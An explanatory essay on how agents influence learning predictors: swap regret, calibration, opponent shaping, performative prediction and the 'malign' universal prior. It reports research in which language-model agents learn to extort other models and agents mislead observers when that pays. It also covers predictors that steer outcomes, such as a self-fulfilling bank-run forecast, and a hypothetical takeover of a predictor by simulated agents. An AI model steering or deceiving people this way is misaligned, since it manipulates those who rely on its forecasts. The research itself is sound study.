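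3. After the round, each copy receives the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by the probability of its own action.

Each copy then has little regret about the decisions it was responsible for. With k actions, the predictor's swap regret is at most k times the external regret of a single copy.

Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can't average more than V in the long run against a predictor with no swap regret. Over the rounds in which such a predictor plays Right, the agent plays its actions in certain proportions, and Right must be nearly a best response to that mix. The agent could therefore have committed to the same mix and got the same response, so its average in those rounds can't be noticeably higher than V. The same is true of the rounds with Left and those with Middle.

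Low swap regret is also necessary to keep an agent from beating its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning algorithm without this guarantee, there is a game in which an agent can beat that value by a fixed amount per round. Each game in the proof is built to exploit a particular algorithm, so that algorithm may not be vulnerable in a given application.

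Protection from exploitation can make a predictor easier to lead. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* gives an example in which the agent has M actions and must find its strategy as leader by trial and error. The number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with M against a mean-based predictor, but only polynomially against any predictor with no swap regret.

The predictor can also commit to a learning algorithm. If the agent knows the algorithm and plans around it, the predictor is the leader in the choice of algorithm. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to find the best no-regret algorithm for a predictor that knows only how likely the agent is to have various payoffs. With this algorithm, the predictor in effect offers the agent a long-run pattern of play and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the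 agent deviates. In some games, exponential weights is a poor choice because another algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some.

### What calibration guarantees

Calibration measures a predictor's forecasts, whereas regret measures its actions, whether or not it makes explicit forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she forecasts.

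Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, use a weaker version that groups forecasts by the response they lead to. Let nₐ be the number of rounds in which the predictor's forecast led it to play action a. Let pₐ(b) be the average probability it gave the agent's action b in those rounds, and let fₐ(b) be how often the agent actually played b. Then

Calibration error for a = (nₐ / T) × max_b |pₐ(b) − fₐ(b)|.

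The predictor is calibrated if this error shrinks towards zero for each of its actions.

The predictor that the agent exploited by switching from Up to Down was badly calibrated. It made the same choices as if it had forecast Down at the frequency seen so far and best-responded to that forecast. From round 511 to round 1,000, the forecast rose from 2% to 50%, averaging about 31%, while the agent played Down every time. The error for Right was therefore 0.49 × 0.69, or about 0.34.

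Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if a predictor best-responds to calibrated forecasts, the agent's best long-run average is exactly its Stackelberg value. The proof that it can't get more has four steps:

1. Group the rounds by the predictor's response.
2. In the group where the predictor played a, every forecast made a the best response. The average of those forecasts therefore makes a the best response too.
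3. If the agent had committed to that average forecast as its strategy, the predictor would have answered with a, and the agent would have got at most V.
4. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the agent's actual behaviour in the group was close to the average forecast. Its average payoff in the group is therefore at most V plus a small error.

If the agent has m actions, the predictor has k, the agent's payoffs lie between 0 and M, and no calibration error exceeds e, its average is at most V + Mmke. (This formula assumes that the predictor breaks ties by a fixed rule.)

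Haghtalab and colleagues show that the agent can reach V by giving it a method that works even if it doesn't know the predictor's payoffs. The agent repeats a strategy until the predictor's forecasts have caught up, observes the response, and uses what it learns to choose the next strategy to try. Once it has found a nearly optimal strategy for which small errors in the forecast won't change the response, it plays that strategy for the rest of the game. The method requires forecasts that are calibrated over any long stretch of rounds, since otherwise the predictor might never catch up.

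Calibration thus limits the agent's influence but doesn't remove it. In the commitment game, an agent that plays L just under a third of the time can lead a calibrated predictor to forecast that frequency and play U. Every forecast is right, but the predictor still earns far less than in the ordinary equilibrium. Some forecasting methods stay calibrated whatever the agent does, but the agent can still choose which behaviour the predictor will correctly forecast.

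### Where the cap is weaker

These results hold in the long run, and convergence can be very slow. In the method of Haghtalab and colleagues, the guaranteed gap between the agent's average and V shrinks roughly like T^(−1/14), so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they show that the agent converges faster if the predictor's forecasts adapt quickly.

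The agent may also earn more than V for a long time while the predictor is still learning. In an example from Hartline, the agent gets 1 if it plays Up and the predictor plays Left, and the predictor gets 0.01 if it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are 0. Since Right is the best response to any strategy that includes Up, the agent's Stackelberg value V is 0. But a predictor that still plays Left half the time against Up loses only 0.005 per round, while the agent gains 0.5. V therefore closely limits the agent's earnings only once the predictor's regret per round is small even compared with 0.01.

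Swap regret is also harder to define in Bayesian games, where players have private information, such as what an item is worth to a bidder, and in extensive-form games such as poker, where a player makes several moves in sequence. Suppose the predictor makes two yes-or-no decisions in each round and says yes to each one half the time. We could describe this as an even mix of "yes to both" and "no to both", or of "yes, then no" and "no, then yes". Replacing "yes to both" with another plan changes the first mix but not the second, so the predictor's swap regret depends on which description we use.

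In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called profile swap regret. It splits the joint record of play into parts in which the two sides act independently, and adds up what the predictor could have gained by best-responding in each part. If the record can be split in several ways, the measure uses the split with the lowest regret. They prove that keeping this measure low is necessary and sufficient to prevent the agent from beating its Stackelberg value in two-player games of these kinds. Calculating the measure from a given record is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can still keep it low. With that algorithm, the agent's total gain above V grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

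The guarantees also change when one agent faces several predictors. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an agent facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners may not reach a Nash equilibrium between themselves.

The agent can also exploit predictors as a group when each has no swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) prove this with a simple game in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*. In each round the agent plays 0 or 1, and two predictors each earn 1 for matching it. The agent earns 1 if the predictors disagree. Both predictors use Blum and Mansour's algorithm and choose their actions independently. If each plays 1 with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

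The agent therefore wants to keep both predictors as uncertain as possible. If it strictly alternates between 0 and 1, neither number is ever ahead by more than one, so the predictors stay close to p = 1/2 and disagree almost half the time. Tossing a fair coin in every round works less well, because one number will usually be ahead by chance and both predictors will lean towards it. No fixed strategy does as well as alternating, even in the long run, though the advantage over a fair coin is small in this example, roughly 0.015 per round.

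Collina and colleagues consider sellers on an online marketplace who use pricing algorithms and want to avoid being manipulated by the marketplace's owner. The sellers could act as a single learner if they shared a secret source of randomness, but competitors may not trust each other or be allowed to share information. The paper gives a set of algorithms that jointly protects the sellers without shared randomness. Each seller also keeps a modified no-swap-regret guarantee, even if others stop using the algorithms. However, the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that any general solution could be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria, a problem for which no efficient method is known.

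### Opponent shaping

In the examples so far, a person devised the agent's plan. Researchers who work on opponent shaping study whether a learning agent can discover such plans by itself. The other learner usually makes no explicit forecasts, but what it has learned reflects how it expects the agent to behave.

The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, from 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters x to increase its payoff V₁(x, y), treating the opponent's parameters y as fixed. A LOLA agent increases

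V₁(x, y + Δy), where Δy = η ∇_y V₂(x, y).

Here Δy is the opponent's next step to increase its own payoff V₂, and η is the size of the step. Since Δy depends on x, the agent can account for how its behaviour will change what the opponent learns.

Ordinary learners usually end up defecting against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when two LOLA agents instead discovered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player defects. But LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule, and it looks only one step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) removed both restrictions in 2022. It treats a series of games as one larger game, in which the agent earns more if the opponent learns what suits the agent. M-FOS agents discovered extortion strategies, which theorists had first described in 2012.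 These strategies make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but give the extorter most of the benefit.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to language models as ShapeLLM. It used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, for both players. The ordinary learner saw the game's rules and the previous round, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred. It was updated only after five sets of 20 rounds, so its training rewarded it for changing the other model's behaviour over several updates. The side that adapted more slowly led, as with Zrnic and colleagues' spammers.

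The table shows the average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

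In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often, then much less, held that lower rate for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally defected almost all the time. In Chicken, the shaper soon stopped swerving, and the learner swerved instead. When two ordinary learners played Chicken, one of them also ended up swerving, but which one varied from run to run.

The last two games show that shaping can help both players. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper got its partner to hunt the stag every time. In the cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The learner learned to cooperate even though its own payoffs stayed the same.

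The learner's large losses suggest that it was weak. It averaged 0.10 in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, although defecting in every round would have earned it at least 1. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A no-regret learner would have averaged about 0 in the long run, but the shaper won almost every round, so the learner's choices must have become predictable. These results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a language model open to shaping, but they don't show that a learner with good regret guarantees would be equally vulnerable.

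Garcia Segura and colleagues tested other explanations for the effect. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past play was not enough to produce it. Shapers did about equally well against learners that started out cooperating roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But all the experiments used one small model and games with two actions per player, and the models could not talk to each other.

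### Shaping models that learn in context

A language model can also adapt during an interaction without any change to its parameters, by picking up patterns in the text it has seen so far. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a varied set of simple opponents learned to adapt in this way, identifying each new opponent from its behaviour and best-responding to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, because another agent could learn to exploit how they adapted. But when two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

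The third step resembles what happened with LOLA, although these agents have no built-in model of how the other learns. Training against a mixture of simple opponents and other learners had the same result. So an agent's ability to adapt made it exploitable when only its opponent could shape the other's learning, and helped produce cooperation when both could.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes an agent that targets the forecast more directly. The agent assumes that observers update their beliefs about it by a version of Bayes' rule, and it chooses actions by calculating how they would change those beliefs over several steps. If there are several observers, it combines the effects on all of them. The method doesn't reward deception or honesty for its own sake, so the agent misleads observers or helps them understand it depending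 on which improves its payoff in the game.

Early evidence doesn't show that language models get steadily better at coping with an opponent that anticipates their learning as they become more capable. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), language models played as a hider or a seeker against a program that models how the other side learns. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. Asking models to reason for longer didn't reliably help either. These comparisons are rough, because prompts and other settings differed between some of the runs, and Qwen2.5 is well behind the best current models.

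## What happens when the agent reacts to a published forecast?

The learning predictors in the previous section never showed the agent their forecasts. Many real forecasts are public, though, and people read them before they act. Suppose a predictor publishes a probability q that the agent will do something, and the agent then does it with probability f(q). The response function f describes how the agent reacts to each possible forecast. A forecast q is a fixed point if f(q) = q, which means it is still accurate after the agent reacts to it.

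If f is flat, the forecast does not change what the agent does. Otherwise, the predictor can influence the agent by choosing q. An agent that can choose f can also influence the predictor.

### When does an accurate public forecast exist?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to them and change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which studied prices. Herbert Simon made an argument similar to theirs the same year about election forecasts, which can win votes for either the leader or the underdog.

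Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that both arguments only need f to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the reaction jump. Since f(q) is a probability, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the difference f(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some q, and that forecast is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts with more than two outcomes.

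Even a contrarian agent can have a fixed point. If f(q) = 1 − q, a forecast of 0.5 is accurate. But if the agent always acts when the forecast is 0.5 or lower and never acts when it is higher, no forecast is accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a wave of Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If a wave never occurs with distancing and always occurs without it, any single forecast will be wrong, although separate forecasts for distancing and no distancing could both be right.

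Even when an accurate forecast exists, a predictor may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's predictor has to know f, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the predictor bases it on a very narrow class of data.

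Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a predictor that could make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even if it doesn't know how many people will believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if it would have been wrong had it stayed private, so the main obstacle is the predictor's credibility.

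The predictor can partly get around an abrupt contrarian by randomising. If it announces 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half, the agent acts half the time, so the forecasts look calibrated to anyone who treats 0.5 and 0.501 as practically the same number. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a predictor can efficiently learn to make forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, however abruptly people react. But these forecasts are of little use here, because the agent always acts after reading 0.5 and never after reading 0.501, and nobody could tell this from either number.

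### Why paying for accuracy fails

A scoring rule pays a predictor according to its forecast and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if a predictor that believes the probability is p can never expect to earn more than it would by reporting p. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less in expectation. One strictly proper rule charges the predictor the squared error, (1 − q)² if the agent acts and q² if it doesn't. With a fixed probability p, the expected charge is

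p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The predictor can't change p(1 − p), so it does best by setting q equal to p. This requires that neither the predictor nor whoever pays it can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues note that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

If the agent reacts to the forecast, the expected charge becomes

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

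The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the agent is. Because the agent reacts to the forecast, the predictor can change both terms, so it may accept some inaccuracy to make the agent more predictable.

Take f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. The only accurate forecast is 0.6.

| Forecast q | True probability f(q) | Inaccuracy term | Unpredictability term | Expected squared error |
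|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The predictor does best by reporting 1, even though it knows that the agent will then act only 80% of the time. Anyone who relies on the forecast will be wrongly certain that the agent will act, and the forecast has also raised the probability of that action from 0.6 to 0.8.

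The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Using it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A predictor that reports 1 and is wrong gets an infinite loss, so it never reports 1 here. Its best report is about 0.82, which makes the true probability about 0.71. This score matters for AI because developers train language models to predict text with an equivalent loss.

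### How inaccurate are the best-scoring forecasts?

Under squared error, if the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and f is smooth, setting the derivative of the expected charge to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − 1/2),

where f′(q) is the slope of f. The report is accurate only if f is flat at that point or q happens to be exactly 1/2. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is a general problem. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response functions with a single fixed point at which some inaccurate report scores better. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero.

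They also limit how inaccurate the best report can be. Let L be the steepest slope of f. For a single yes-or-no event, their bounds amount to the following:

- Under squared error, the report differs from the true probability by at most L/2.
- Under the logarithmic score, it differs by at most about 0.22L.
- If L is below 1, the report under squared error is at most L / (2(1 − L)) away from the fixed point.

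In the example above, L is 0.5, so the first bound is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. A predictor with little influence over the agent therefore has little reason to misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly chosen linear response functions with five possible outcomes. Under a rule equivalent to squared error, the distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10. The predictor knows f exactly in these toy cases, so they are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

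Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small for any given L. But under any such rule, the penalty for a given error must vary enormously with the probability. They imagine an expert who would be paid millions of dollars for forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents for forecasts near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the worst-case inaccuracy below a certain level, which is roughly proportional to L when L is small.

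A predictor that influences outcomes may also prefer one accurate forecast to another. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The predictor prefers 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.6 because the outcome is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others is never the best-scoring one.

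The predictor can do even better by forecasting a bank run with 100% probability. The actual probability is then 94.6%, and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A predictor that minimizes this error would therefore almost certainly cause a bank run, even though a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate.

### How an agent can offer predictability

An agent that can choose f can exploit this preference for predictable outcomes. Suppose a lender relies on a predictor's forecast of whether a contractor will finish a job on time, so the contractor wants the predictor to publish a probability of 1. The contractor commits to finishing on time if the forecast is 1 and to letting a coin toss decide if it is anything else.

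| Forecast | Probability that the contractor finishes on time | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Any other | 0.5 | More than 0.25 |

Forecasts of 1 and 0.5 are both accurate, but a predictor that minimizes squared error reports 1. The contractor in effect gets the forecast it wants by being predictable if that forecast is published.

The contractor could have got the same forecast by promising to finish on time whatever the predictor said, but the conditional offer works even if the contractor isn't fully reliable. Suppose it finishes on time only 80% of the time after a forecast of 1, and still tosses a coin after any other forecast. The predictor still reports 1, because that has an expected squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and the lender is misled. Any reliability above 75% is enough to get a forecast of 1. If the contractor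 had finished 80% of its jobs on time regardless of the forecast, the predictor would have reported 0.8.

Under the logarithmic score, the contractor couldn't get a forecast of 1 this way, but it could get 0.9. Suppose it finishes on time 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.9 and 50% of the time after any other forecast. The forecaster's expected loss is then about 0.54 for reporting 0.9 and at least 0.69 for reporting anything else.

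The offer works only under demanding conditions:

- **Knowledge.** The contractor has to see the forecast before it acts, and it has to know that the predictor's reward depends on accuracy. To be as unreliable as possible, it also has to know the scoring rule.
- **Commitment.** It has to be bound to toss the coin after an unwelcome forecast, even if it would then rather do something definite. If the predictor expected the contractor to give up after a forecast of 0, reporting 0 would be just as safe as reporting 1. The contractor also has to keep its promise after a forecast of 1, when the lender has already paid.
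- **Unpredictability.** The predictor must not be able to foresee the coin toss. If it could, it would simply forecast the result.
- **A predictor that plans.** The predictor has to know the contractor's response function and choose its report with the effect in mind.

Whether an AI model would meet the last condition depends on how developers train it. *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful predictive model would choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast gave it the best score. In one of its examples, a worker in an AI lab asks the model whether a colleague will denounce him. His reaction could make either answer come true, so the model would give the answer that made events easier to predict.

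The post's author later retracted the argument as it applies to generative models, which learn to match the distribution of their data. Suppose such a model predicts outcome A 70% of the time and outcome B 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. The new data will then also be 70% A and 30% B, so training does not push the model to predict B more often, even if B is easier to predict.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

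Research on performative prediction distinguishes predictors that adapt to what they observe from predictors that also plan for their own effect. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020 for machine-learning models. Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results from deploying model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average loss on data from D.

- A model θ is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
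- A model θ is **performatively optimal** if Risk(θ, D(θ)) is as low as possible, with each model judged on the data that it would produce.

When the model is a single published probability q and the loss is squared error, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where f(q) = q. If f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 1. The optimal forecast minimizes the predictor's loss, but it need not be accurate or good for anyone else.

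Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces a predictor's loss by fitting the data as they are now, from steering, which reduces it by changing the data to make them easier to fit. Suppose the predictor has been publishing 0.6. Judged against the agent's current behaviour, a forecast of 1 would raise the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.40. But publishing 1 changes the agent's behaviour and reduces the error to 0.20, so the gain from steering outweighs the poorer fit.

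A predictor that retrains usually learns without steering. If it starts at 0 and then always publishes the frequency that its last forecast produced, its forecasts are 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 0.6. As with the platform whose users altered their data, convergence is certain only if the data don't react too strongly to each new model. A strong reaction can prevent convergence even when an accurate forecast exists. Against the smooth contrarian with f(q) = 1 − q, a predictor that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever and never reaches the accurate forecast of 0.5.

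A predictor that retrains in this way would not respond to the contractor's offer. If it starts at 0.5, the contractor finishes on time half the time, so it keeps reporting 0.5. Both 0.5 and 1 are stable, so its starting point determines which one it publishes.

Oesterheld and colleagues relate the distinction between fixed points and performatively optimal reports to decision theory. Suppose the agent works out the forecast for itself instead of reading it, so the predictor's report doesn't cause the agent's reaction. A predictor that follows causal decision theory then treats the agent's behaviour as given and can settle only on a fixed point. One that follows evidential decision theory chooses the performatively optimal report, as it would if the agent read the report.

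Researchers disagree about whether steering is desirable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* criticises calibrated predictors for not steering. In its example, the true probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower otherwise. A predictor that randomises between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Reporting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues, who are concerned with the safety of advanced AI predictors, prefer a predictor that doesn't choose among outcomes to improve its score. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly argue that an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters, even if a more complex method would be more accurate.

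How much a predictor can steer people depends on how many of them rely on it. A traffic service with millions of users changes the traffic, while a small competitor hardly does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's "performative power" as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. Under certain conditions, this power limits how much the firm can gain by steering people. In one simple model, having just two firms with interchangeable services reduces each firm's power to zero.

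### When the people reacting are strategic

Strategic people often react abruptly. In the standard model, applicants alter their data if they would gain more than they lose by doing so, so a tiny change in the predictor's model can make many of them switch at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in this model, stable points can disappear when some of the population doesn't act strategically. The 1954 arguments therefore make a substantial assumption about strategic agents when they require reactions to be continuous.

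People may also care about what others will do, and use the forecast to find out. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a group avoids a possible disaster only if enough members cooperate. Cooperating requires a sacrifice, which is worthwhile for someone whose contribution determines whether the group has enough cooperators. A predictor publishes a forecast of what each person will do. If everyone trusts the forecast completely, each person cooperates only if the forecast implies that the group would be exactly one cooperator short without them. A forecast then comes true if it describes a Nash equilibrium.

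Suppose a group of ten needs six cooperators, and after each round the predictor forecasts that everyone will repeat their last action. The result depends on the first forecast.

| Cooperators in first forecast | What people do | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | These six cooperate, because each is needed | The forecast stays accurate and the group succeeds |
| 5 | These five defect and the other five cooperate | The two halves keep swapping, always one cooperator short |
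| Any other number | Nobody cooperates | The predictor forecasts no cooperation and is always right |

If the predictor chose its first forecast by tossing a coin for each person, it would name exactly six cooperators only about 21% of the time, and the group would fail in all other cases. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that retraining for accuracy can lead to the lowest possible welfare with high probability. A forecast that six particular people will cooperate and a forecast that nobody will are equally accurate, so training for accuracy alone doesn't favor the first.

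Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to success. Suppose three neighbours live in a row, and each has a group made up of themselves and whoever lives next door. A group succeeds if at least two-thirds of its members cooperate, so the two end groups need both members and the middle group needs two of its three. All three groups succeed only if everyone cooperates. But if that is the forecast, the middle neighbour defects, because the other two are enough for their own group. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will cooperate.

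A slightly false forecast works better. If the predictor announces that the middle neighbour and one of the others will cooperate, each of the three neighbours thinks their own contribution is needed. All three then cooperate, so the forecast is wrong about one of them.

A predictor might not be able to repeat this for long. In the full model, people trust the published forecasts less when their own expectations explain their neighbours' behaviour better. Góis and colleagues developed a method that chooses forecasts to increase cooperation, using knowledge of how people react to them. In their experiments, it achieved higher welfare, but its forecasts were somewhat less accurate. They don't consider it ethical to publish deliberately wrong forecasts, but they point out that a predictor may still have to choose between several forecasts that would each come true.

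## Can an agent that is only hypothetical, or does not exist yet, influence a predictor?

In every case so far, the predicted agent exists when the predictor makes its forecast. But a predictor sometimes has to consider agents that may not exist, either to explain its data or to answer a question about the future. If it assigns some probability to such an agent being the source of the data it is forecasting, its forecast depends on what that agent would choose. Much of the debate concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data.

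### The universal prior

The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, treats every computer program as a possible explanation. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string of data x is proportional to

Σ 2^(−L(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

To predict the next bit, the predictor discards the programs that don't fit the data so far and compares the total weights of those that continue with 0 and those that continue with 1. Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit, a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 15-bit program that prints 0101 followed by ones. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

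This method can make only a limited number of errors. In the standard version, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, and a K-bit program that generates the data always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, so this can happen at most K times.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next bit. The weights also depend on the programming language. With enough data, predictors that use different languages come to agree, but an agent that acts on its forecasts may never collect enough. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with the universal prior, misbehaves drastically with some languages because it explores too little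 to correct the bias.

### How agents inside a program could steer the forecast

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of these programs could gain control of the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with an analogy. In a version of Python where programmers had to type every letter of a command ten times, the shortest way to write most long programs would be to use the one command that runs ordinary Python code. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate a different, simpler universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on the result.

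The argument has four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which agents with goals evolve.
2. These agents work out that their universe is simple enough to have weight in the universal prior, and which of its features a program would probably read out as its output.
3. They look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and they output the data that the predictor there has seen. Their program keeps its weight while others drop out.
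4. At the decisive moment, they output whatever will lead the predictor's users to do what the agents want.

The agents would then have the same kind of influence as the agent in the commitment game, because their choice determines the forecast. The predictor knows them only as part of a program it is considering, and its calculation is the same whether or not they exist in any other sense.

To show how short such a program could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take about 4 to 6 bytes in a suitable language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 more could describe which cell to read and how often. The total is about 16 bytes, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. The 8-byte guess is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu supports it by pointing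 to a self-replicating pattern of only 12 cells in a related game, and such a pattern is far simpler than a civilisation.

The second premise requires the agents to guess how a program reads their universe, because they can't see its output. The simplest method might be to read one cell from the first moment on, but those readings would begin long before any agents evolved. Xu reports Christiano's reply that an honest program can't start at the beginning of our universe either, because it has to pick out one person's typing from a certain date. The agents could also send their message through many likely channels at once.

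### Is the direct explanation shorter?

The agents gain control only if their program is about as short as the programs that describe the data directly, or shorter. A direct program has to specify our universe and then the source of the data within it, such as one camera on one planet. The agents can save some of the bits this takes by ignoring places where their influence would be useless. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those targets would save 30 to 40 bits, which is less than the 128 bits needed to specify a 16-byte universe. The remaining savings would have to come from ignoring places where nobody makes decisions.

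Cohen and Hutter object in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a program could save the same number of bits without any agents. It could contain a rule for finding important, exploitable places and pick one directly. The table compares the three kinds of program. The 128-bit figure is Xu's, and the other numbers are invented.

| Program | Bits for the universe or rule | Bits to locate the data | Total |
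|---|---|---|---|
| Considers every place | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Simulates agents who choose an important place | 128 | 100 | 228 |
| Uses a rule to choose an important place | 120 | 100 | 220 |

With these numbers, the agents have far more weight than the first program but only 1/256 of the weight of the third. If the rule took 136 bits instead of 120, they would have 256 times its weight. The dispute is about whether it takes more bits to define an important place or to describe a universe whose inhabitants will look for one, and nobody has calculated either number. Cohen and Hutter think the rule is much simpler, partly because intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily devote resources to such an abstract and unverifiable benefit.

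### Can the agents afford to deviate?

One objection to the fourth premise is that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the deviation follows from the agents' reasoning, which the program already produces by running its simple laws, so nobody has to write it in separately.

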